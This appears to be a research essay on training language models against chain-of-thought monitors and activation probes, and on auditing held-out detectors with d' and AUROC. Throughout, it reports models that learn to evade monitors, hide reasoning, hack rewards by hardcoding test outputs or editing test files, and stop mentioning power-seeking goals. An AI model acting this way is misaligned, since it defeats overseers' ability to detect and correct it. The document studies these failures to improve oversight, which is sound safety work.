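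The experiment by Baker and colleagues is a clear case of conflict, because the tests rewarded cheating while the monitor penalised reasoning about it. The same monitor would cause less conflict on tasks that didn't reward cheating. A reward for reasoning in clear language seems closer to orthogonal, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests this difference may explain why training for legibility seems less worrying than training against a cheating detector. So a developer can't tell whether a monitor is safe to train against without looking at what the task rewards.

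### Pressure on the answer alone

The obvious precaution is to let the monitor read only the answer, but the reasoning can still change. Write $c$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer that follows it. The monitor's score $D(y)$ depends only on the answer, so the reward is $r(y)-\lambda D(y)$. The probability of the whole text is $\pi_\theta(c)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid c)$, and its logarithm splits into two parts. For one sampled text, the update therefore follows

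$$\big(r(y)-\lambda D(y)\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c)\big].$$

The penalty on the answer multiplies both terms in the square brackets, including the one that makes the reasoning more or less likely.

Suppose the monitor flags 80% of the assistant's answers when its reasoning openly mentions changing the test, and 30% when it doesn't. With $\lambda=0.5$, the average penalty is 0.40 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. If both earn the same task reward, training favours reasoning that doesn't mention changing the test, even though the monitor never reads the reasoning. The model produces fewer flagged answers, which is welcome, but the cheating that remains now tends to follow reasoning that gives no warning.

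Training a model's answers can also change its reasoning, because the same parameters write both. A model that learns to avoid some kind of statement in its answers may avoid it in its reasoning too, even if the update never rewards that. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that training is largely responsible. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between the chain of thought and the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer, so training pressure on one also affects the other. He doesn't think the main cause is the occasions when Anthropic accidentally scored the reasoning.

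The formula suggests a partial remedy, which is to apply the penalty only to the words of the answer:

$$r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c)+\big(r(y)-\lambda D(y)\big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid c).$$

The monitor's score no longer directly makes any reasoning more or less likely, so it also no longer directly discourages bad plans. If cheating earns a higher task reward, training can keep reinforcing plans to cheat while teaching the model not to carry them out. An overseer may accept this because a visible plan is easier to catch than a hidden one. Reasoning and answering still share parameters after this change. A developer could use separate sets of parameters for each, but would have to store and train both.

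*Spillover* is the effect that training on a model's outputs has on its reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers it quite plausible that spillover and training new models on text written by old ones each damage monitoring more than a small amount of accidental training on the reasoning itself. Training on old models' text can pass on reasoning that was already hard to monitor. Avoiding training against monitors that read the chain of thought may therefore not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring.

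### How much a model needs to write down

Whether a model can keep its answers while changing its written reasoning depends on how much it needs that text to reach them. Greenblatt thinks training against the chain of thought mostly changes a model's tendency to write down reasoning it doesn't need to write down, and he doesn't expect it to make the model much better at doing hard reasoning unseen. If he is right, an overseer would no longer see many of the model's casual admissions but could still follow a long, difficult plan.

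OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, and how well it can shape its chain of thought on purpose, an ability called *controllability*. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found low controllability across leading reasoning models and treated this as a reason for confidence in monitoring.

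The November study is less reassuring. It finds that base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Developers make these changes to improve performance, with no monitor in the reward. OpenAI acknowledges that controllability and the ability to do without written reasoning are imperfect measures of monitorability, but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

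Ordinary training can also help for a while. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that monitorability can improve during reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, even though nothing rewards the improvement. It attributes the improvement mostly to models reasoning in narrower and more predictable ways, which gives little reason to expect it to last, and it cites other work in which monitorability plateaued or declined with longer training. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder tasks. This weakens the hope that hard tasks, where a model should most need to write out its reasoning, will make that reasoning visible.

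### What the laboratories disclosed

Anthropic states in the April risk update that it doesn't train against monitoring based on chains of thought or activations, with two exceptions for Mythos Preview. First, filters that could read the reasoning had screened some of the training data from earlier models. Second, a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error affected office work, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a few science and engineering environments. Anthropic was unsure how the error had affected the final model, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

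Redwood Research pointed out that this wasn't the first such incident at Anthropic and praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect training on chains of thought, scanned its earlier runs, and found that it had made the same mistake.

| Models | What happened | Share of episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Oversight saw the reasoning, apparently because priorities were unclear | Not given |
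| Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Reward code could read the reasoning | About 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | A language-model grader could read the reasoning | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Reasoning leaked into the reward calculation | At least 2.7% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to Webull, Anthropic aims to bring the figure below 0.1% with new controls.

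#### Finding a leak

Redwood Research thinks that inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of episodes, provided the inspector knew to look for it. The chance of missing it would have been $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. To be 95% sure of finding a leak that affects 0.1% of episodes, an auditor would need to inspect about 3,000 episodes.

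Redwood also suggests an automatic test in which the developer changes the reasoning in a sample of episodes, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable process should have taken a couple of weeks. An auditor should ask for the results of this test, because a description of the pipeline shows only what the developer intended the reward to depend on.

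#### Whether the exposure did damage

OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading probably had no substantial effect. It found no easily measurable difference in the rewards when the grader could see the reasoning, and the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant through the affected training. It also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no change in the score.

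Redwood Research reviewed a draft and mostly agreed, saying that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It remains concerned about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, a model might mention power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, or about 15 episodes in every million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). If the grader marked down only those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its general monitorability score. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

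A small fraction of a huge training run can still contain many tokens. OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's verdicts. If it did, and the run covered ten trillion tokens, then the pressure reached up to 1.5 billion tokens. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on several features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Those features didn't change substantially, though all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had. But a rare admission may disappear at a different rate from a confident tone, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test properties closer to the ones Redwood is worried about.

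Even in Redwood's bad scenario, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But overseers would lose the earlier evidence that the model had bad aims, and a later model trained on its text might also learn not to mention such aims.

### Text monitors and probes as training signals

If a developer has to include a detector in the reward, there is a case for choosing a probe over a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A developer can train spare probes on other data and other layers, keep them out of the model's training, and fit new ones to the finished model. In the experiments by Fel and colleagues, a refitted linear probe usually recovered what the original had lost. Text monitors have no equivalent remedy. A developer can write a better prompt for the monitor or use a stronger model, but if the reasoning has moved out of the text and into the activations,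 every text monitor will miss it. People also can't read activations directly, so damaging a probe doesn't take away something they were reading themselves.

The opposing argument is that the chain of thought is the signal most worth protecting, because it is the only detailed one that a person can check without trusting another tool. Nanda, who defends research into training on internals, agrees that chains of thought are easy to read and clearly useful, and says this made it easier to win the argument against training on them.

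Training against a probe instead of a text monitor can still make the chain of thought less informative, because it also puts indirect pressure on the reasoning.

In the debate over Nanda's post, however, the commenter Bronson Schoen observed that a developer who spoils the chain of thought can still examine the activations behind it. The strength of this argument depends on how good the probes are. Detectors that lose much of their accuracy when someone rewords a request are a poor replacement for a readable account of what the model was doing. Until probes do better on such tests, a developer takes the larger risk by giving up readable reasoning on the assumption that probes can replace it.

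### The case for training on some monitors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) acknowledges most of these dangers but still argues for some training on imperfect measures of good behaviour, possibly including some that read the chain of thought. Its argument depends on combining several strong, different measures. Each may miss many kinds of misbehaviour, but the kinds that all of them miss could be few and hard to learn, which would make honest work the easier solution. The post cites a handful of supporting experiments, but they are modest evidence about a much more capable model, which may find solutions that the tested models did not.

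It also proposes responses to misbehaviour other than a penalty. When a monitor detects misbehaviour, the developer can repair the task that rewarded it or drop the episode from training. A language model could also describe what went wrong at several levels of generality, and the developer could turn that description into a principle to train the model on. These responses should put less pressure on the monitor than subtracting its score from every reward, but they depend just as much on the monitor detecting the problem.

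Anthropic describes a similar approach for Mythos Preview. It added environments that tempt the model to exceed its permissions or the scope of its task, after seeing such behaviour in early internal use. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for completing the task, so misbehaving covertly earns no extra reward. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, this removes the conflict. The method works only for behaviour that the developer has already noticed and can recognise in a purpose-built task.

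OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* is also disputed. A copy of the model receives written safety rules and instructions to reason about them, and the developer trains the model to imitate the copy's reasoning and answers. In the original version, the judge used in the later reinforcement-learning stage doesn't see the reasoning. According to the April post, the imitation stage is probably fine, because the reasoning and the answers follow the same rules and the model has little opportunity to learn hidden reasoning. Schoen objects that OpenAI uses the method without having measured whether it leads to concealment. A reader of Redwood's review worries more generally that imitation may teach a model that its reasoning should look nice.

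Byrnes makes a more basic objection about AI systems that keep learning after release. If the developer uses a fixed judge to keep such a system well behaved, strong optimisation will eventually produce behaviour that fools the judge. If the optimisation is weak, the system will drift until small corrections no longer bring it back. Letting the system judge itself doesn't help, because its judgement drifts too. The April post replies that regular correction from several different judges could keep the drift within bounds, but it presents this as a moderately optimistic guess, and nobody has run such a system long enough to test it.

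The post supports using monitors in training to reduce careless work and reward hacking, but it says that if developers catch a model scheming, or deliberately working against them, they should probably not deploy it at all. To follow that advice, developers have to know why a model misbehaved, which is the question its written reasoning is most useful for answering.

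## Checking that a held-out detector still works

A developer needs at least one detector that played no part in training to judge the finished model, whichever monitors were used in training. MacDermott calculates that such a held-out detector is very valuable, but the calculation assumes that the detector works as well after training as before. It may not, even if its score never enters the reward, because training changes the text and activations that every detector takes as input.

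### Measuring how well a detector separates cases

AUROC is a poor gauge of small losses in a very good detector, because it is already close to 1. Researchers therefore often use a second measure, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the gap between the mean scores of unwanted and acceptable answers, counted in standard deviations:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{unwanted}}-\mu_{\text{acceptable}}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

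Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. If we draw one score from each set, the difference between them has a mean of $d'$ standard deviations and a spread of $\sqrt2$ standard deviations. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

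In one training run by Aether Research, the $d'$ of a held-out monitor fell from 3.75 to 1.25. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives 2.65 and 0.88, which the formula converts to AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.812. Aether reports 0.996 and 0.810, which agree within rounding.

An AUROC of 0.81 may sound tolerable. But *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives the share of unwanted cases that a detector catches at a false-alarm rate $f$:

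$$\text{share caught}=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(f)+d'\big).$$

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor would have caught 98% of cheats before training and 35% after.

The same formula shows why AUROC can mislead near the top of its range. If $d'$ falls from 5 to 4, AUROC drops only from 0.9998 to 0.9977. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of cheats the detector misses rises from about 3% to 18%.

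#### When the spreads differ

Cheating answers often vary more than honest ones, and then the simple formula is wrong. If the scores of honest answers have a standard deviation of 1, and those of cheating answers have a mean $\mu$ higher and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the AUROC is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2})$, as *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* sets out.

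The mistake matters most if an auditor has only yes-or-no verdicts and calculates $d'$ from the two alarm rates by rearranging the formula for the share caught. If $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1.25$, this method gives a $d'$ of 1.8 when the threshold is one standard deviation above the acceptable mean and 2.2 when it is three above, even though the detector hasn't improved.

*Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* (Levi, Danino and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem in simulated memory experiments and recommends a variant, $d_a$, which divides the gap by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. In the example, $d_a$ is 1.77 at every threshold. Estimating $d_a$ requires results at several thresholds, so a developer should store a detector's scores as well as its alarms.

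### Two failures that look the same at the old threshold

In this invented example, a detector raises the alarm above 0.65, and training lowers every score by 0.3.

| Answer | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cheat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cheat | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The detector used to catch all three cheats and now catches none. This is evasion, because the detector's scores still separate the two groups as well as before. The means are still 0.4 apart and each group's standard deviation is still 0.1, so $d'$ is 4 both times, and moving the threshold to 0.35 restores perfect detection.

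Now suppose that training lowers only the cheats' scores, and by more.

| Answer | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cheat | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cheat | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Again there are no alarms at a threshold of 0.65, but this time the detector has degraded and changing the threshold can't fix it. $d'$ is zero, and any threshold low enough to catch all the cheats also flags all the honest answers.

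Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, measured a nearly pure case of evasion. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on coding problems whose grader it could trick, with gradients running through a fixed activation detector. They did three training runs with each of four detectors, then fed each trained model 553 answers from an earlier experiment, 278 of which contained cheating. In all twelve runs, the detector used in training flagged none of the answers. Yet one of the detectors still separated cheating passages from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993.

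The alarms also stopped going off in runs where the model had almost stopped cheating, so good behaviour after training is no evidence that the detector could detect bad behaviour later.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu put a detector's score into the reward without gradients, the detector kept flagging nearly all of the cheating answers. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, but with gradients it eventually returned in most. This is one of the closest comparisons available of the same detector with and without a gradient, and it favours leaving the gradient out. However, the gradient wasn't the only difference, because the version without gradients also denied heavily flagged answers the reward for passing the tests.

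### The Aether experiments

The detectors in those runs were all used in training. In July 2026, Aether Research reported what happens to detectors held out of training. The group trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems where the reward depended on a single visible test, so the model could pass by writing the expected output into its program. Honest runs reached a task score of at most about 60%, so cheating could raise the score substantially.

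Aether used two language models as monitors. The weaker one, Anthropic's Haiku 3, had an AUROC of 0.9 on example cheats, and the stronger, Deepseek-chat, had 0.99. Each came in two versions, one that read only the answer and one that also read the chain of thought. Aether also trained two linear probes, one on honest and cheating solutions to these same problems and the other on different data.

In each run except the controls, Aether subtracted one detector's score from the reward and left the other detectors out. The penalty was usually as large as the reward for passing, but some runs used half that amount or raised it gradually from zero, so that cheating had a chance to appear. The control runs had no detector in the reward.

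Both probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so all the pressure on them was indirect, and any decline in a probe's performance came from a change in the text the model wrote.

#### Which detectors weakened together

Most detectors separated cheats from honest answers slightly less well after training, even in the control runs, which had no detector in the reward. Aether suspects this happened because the model cheated more and its answers no longer resembled the original ones. The table gives the average changes in $d'$ beyond those in the control runs, for runs in which the model cheated on more than 10% of answers at some point.

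| Detector in the reward | Effect on the held-out detectors |
| --- | --- |
| Strong language-model monitor | Most separated the cases better |
| Weak language-model monitor | The probes separated them worse |
| Probe | All the language-model monitors separated them much worse |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where training on a probe seems to have hurt the language-model monitors more than it hurt the other probe, though the error bars are too wide to be confident of that. A developer who holds out a text monitor because it works nothing like the probe in the reward could be relying on a detector that training has damaged.

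Evasion followed a somewhat different pattern. When one version of the weak monitor rated cheats as less suspicious, the other did too. Training on language-model monitors mildly lowered the probes' scores for cheats. Training on probes also lowered the language-model monitors' scores, but seemingly less often.

The model rarely fooled the strong monitor, and it explored cheating against it only when the penalty was very low. The few times the strong monitor's suspicion score dropped a little, the other detectors' scores generally dropped too, and the weak monitor's by at least as much. This suggests that a model able to fool the strong monitor would fool all six detectors, but that extrapolates from very small drops, often only from 1.0 to 0.9.

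Across the experiments, suspicion scores moved together more than $d'$ did. If that holds elsewhere, a held-out detector is more likely to be evaded than degraded, and a new threshold will often make it work again.

#### A detector that becomes too suspicious

The fall from 3.75 to 1.25 came from a run that trained on the weak monitor with access to the chain of thought. The held-out detector was the strong monitor with the same access. It still gave cheats high scores, but it had begun to give them to honest answers too, because the model's text had changed in both kinds of answer. The probes failed in the same way and ended with a $d'$ of zero.

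Neither invented table covers this case. An auditor who tested the strong monitor only on known cheats would find it as sensitive as before. To discover the problem, the auditor would also have to test it on honest answers.

#### How much weight the results can bear

Aether trained one model a few dozen times in one environment, and most of the comparisons rest on a handful of runs. Some results remain unexplained, including cases where the detector in the reward degraded less than the ones outside it. The group says it couldn't have predicted whether training on language models would help or harm probes, or whether training on probes would help or harm language models. The evidence is enough to show that keeping a detector out of the reward doesn't guarantee it will keep working, but too limited to establish which pairs are safe for a developer to use.

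Wong and colleagues found something similar with text monitors alone. In three runs that penalised what one judge flagged, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. Three other judges, built on models from different developers, were not used in the reward, but their accuracy still dropped by 30% to 34%. The uncertainty is again large, with a plausible range of 12% to 48% for one judge. All four judges had done about equally well on a test before training, so the test did not predict these drops.

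### A procedure for checking

#### Hold out detectors that read different things

Four language models that read the same answer with the same prompt work almost like a single detector. A better held-out set combines different kinds of detectors, such as a probe on the live model, a monitor that reads the full record of what the model did, and a program that checks for a particular kind of cheating. The Aether results show that variety isn't enough, so a developer should also test the chosen combination in a small training run before relying on it in a large one.

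A held-out detector has to be kept out of more than the reward. If a developer uses it to filter the training data or choose the penalty's strength, the finished model has been selected partly for scoring well on it. Training pressure on a model's answers can also spill over indirectly into its reasoning, and a list of what entered the reward won't reveal this.

#### Record baselines and run a control

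Before training, the developer should run every detector on a fixed set of labelled answers, exactly as it will run during training, and save the scores, the threshold, $d'$ and AUROC. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes a probe that had an AUROC of 0.775 when it read the end of the model's code. In training it read a different position, after an added question and answer, and its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step. The model ended up cheating on more than 95% of answers in all three runs. Scoring a few known cheats in the training setup would have exposed the mistake before the first update.

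A control run repeats the training without any detector in the reward. Suppose a held-out detector's $d'$ falls from 3.0 to 2.0 in the real run and from 3.0 to 2.6 in the control. Then only 0.6 of the fall is due to the detector in the reward. But one run of each kind isn't enough to establish this. If $d'$ varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, even comparing three real runs with three controls gives a standard error of 0.4, so a difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. For a large model, even one control may cost too much. The developer will then have to run the controls on a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

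#### Separate changes in text from changes in activations

For a probe, the developer can combine old and new answers with the original and the trained model:

| Answers | Model whose activations the probe reads | What a decline indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old, labelled | Original | Nothing; this is the baseline |
| Old, labelled | Trained | The activations have changed |
| New, labelled | Original | The text has changed |
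| New, labelled | Trained | Either or both, as in real use |

The replay by Ustaomeroglu and Qu belongs in the second row. It needs no new labels, so a developer can repeat it often. But as they point out, it tests recognition of supplied text and can't show whether the detector works on what the trained model now writes. This limit is clearest with a text monitor, which gives old answers the same scores however much the model has changed.

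Wong and colleagues compared the original model's activations with the trained model's throughout training runs that included a probe penalty. The model first cheated in text that the probe already misjudged, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. Someone who examined only the final model would have found both changes but not their order.

#### Check during training, but don't select on the result

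Detectors in the Aether runs tended to degrade gradually, so a few checks during training give the developer a chance to stop a run while the detector still works.

Each check also gives developers a chance to optimise against the detector. Suppose ten finished models all cheat equally often, and a held-out detector would flag 10% of answers from each. If an auditor tests 100 answers per model, the estimates will typically be off by about three percentage points through chance alone, and the lowest of the ten will typically be near 5%. A developer who releases that model and quotes its 5% has halved the apparent cheating rate without making any model cheat less. If the models do differ, choosing the lowest score also tends to favour models whose cheating the detector misses.

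Frequent checks find damage sooner, but they also tempt developers to adjust the training until the score improves. One compromise is to use some held-out detectors on a few dates fixed in advance, with a written rule for when to stop the run, and to leave another detector unused until the end. If the run stops, the developer should look for the cause before restarting. Restarting with new settings until the check passes also selects for runs that pass those detectors, so after several rounds they are no longer held out. Only the unused detector can still give a result unaffected by this selection, and only the first time it is used.

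#### Reset thresholds and fit a fresh probe

Resetting a threshold requires new honest answers from the trained model, and a separate set to measure the result. Some of the answers the developer takes to be honest may be hidden cheats, which can make the threshold too high. Suppose 2% of them are cheats, and the detector correctly scores all of these above the honest answers. If the developer sets the threshold to flag the top 1%, it will still miss half the cheats.

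If a new threshold doesn't help, the developer can train a new probe on the new model, as Wehner and Fritz did. Even if the new probe works, the old one still doesn't, and it may be the one running in the service. The new probe's success is also little evidence that it can detect kinds of cheating missing from its training examples.

When a fixed detector fails, it can also be unclear whether the detector has stopped working or the concept has gone from the layer. Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring to distinguish these cases. In their experiments with image classifiers, two methods of removing a concept left information that a probe using squares and products of the activations could still recover. A developer should therefore try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the information is lost. Even if that probe fails, the information may remain in a layer that nobody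 tested.

#### Get the truth from somewhere else

The $d'$, AUROC and fresh-probe checks all need answers that someone has labelled correctly without using the detector under test. The detector's own median score can be the same whether a model cheats occasionally or almost always, as Zhou and Tao found. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same detector, changing only the random seed. The detector's median score ended at zero in every run, but the shares of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one, which the model had never seen, were 16%, 88% and 94%. With a second detector, the median again ended at zero in all three runs, and the shares were 9%, 13% and 93%.

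*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this. If an automatic checker accepts the same answers whether all of them are honest or some are cheats, the rewards are the same, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. A monitor that has only those records must raise the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. It can do better only with outside knowledge that links an answer's content to whether it is correct.

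Hidden tests provide such knowledge for code, but imperfectly. An honest program with a bug can fail them. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, a coding agent passed both the visible and the hidden tests three times with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. Another model edited the test file but still submitted a correct program, so hidden tests alone would not have revealed the edit.

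Labelled examples of cheating also become scarce when training succeeds. With 50 cheats and 50 honest answers, an estimate of $d'$ near 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.2. If the trained model cheats on 1% of problems, finding 50 cheats means labelling about 5,000 answers. The developer can add planted cases, such as answers from a model deliberately trained to cheat, but those may not resemble the cheating that survived training.

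*EvilGenie* found language-model judges highly effective at recognising cheating, so they are an easy source of labels. They are reasonable for testing a probe but much weaker for testing a text monitor, because Wong and colleagues' judges lost accuracy together. A cheat that both the monitor and the judge missed would be recorded as an honest answer.
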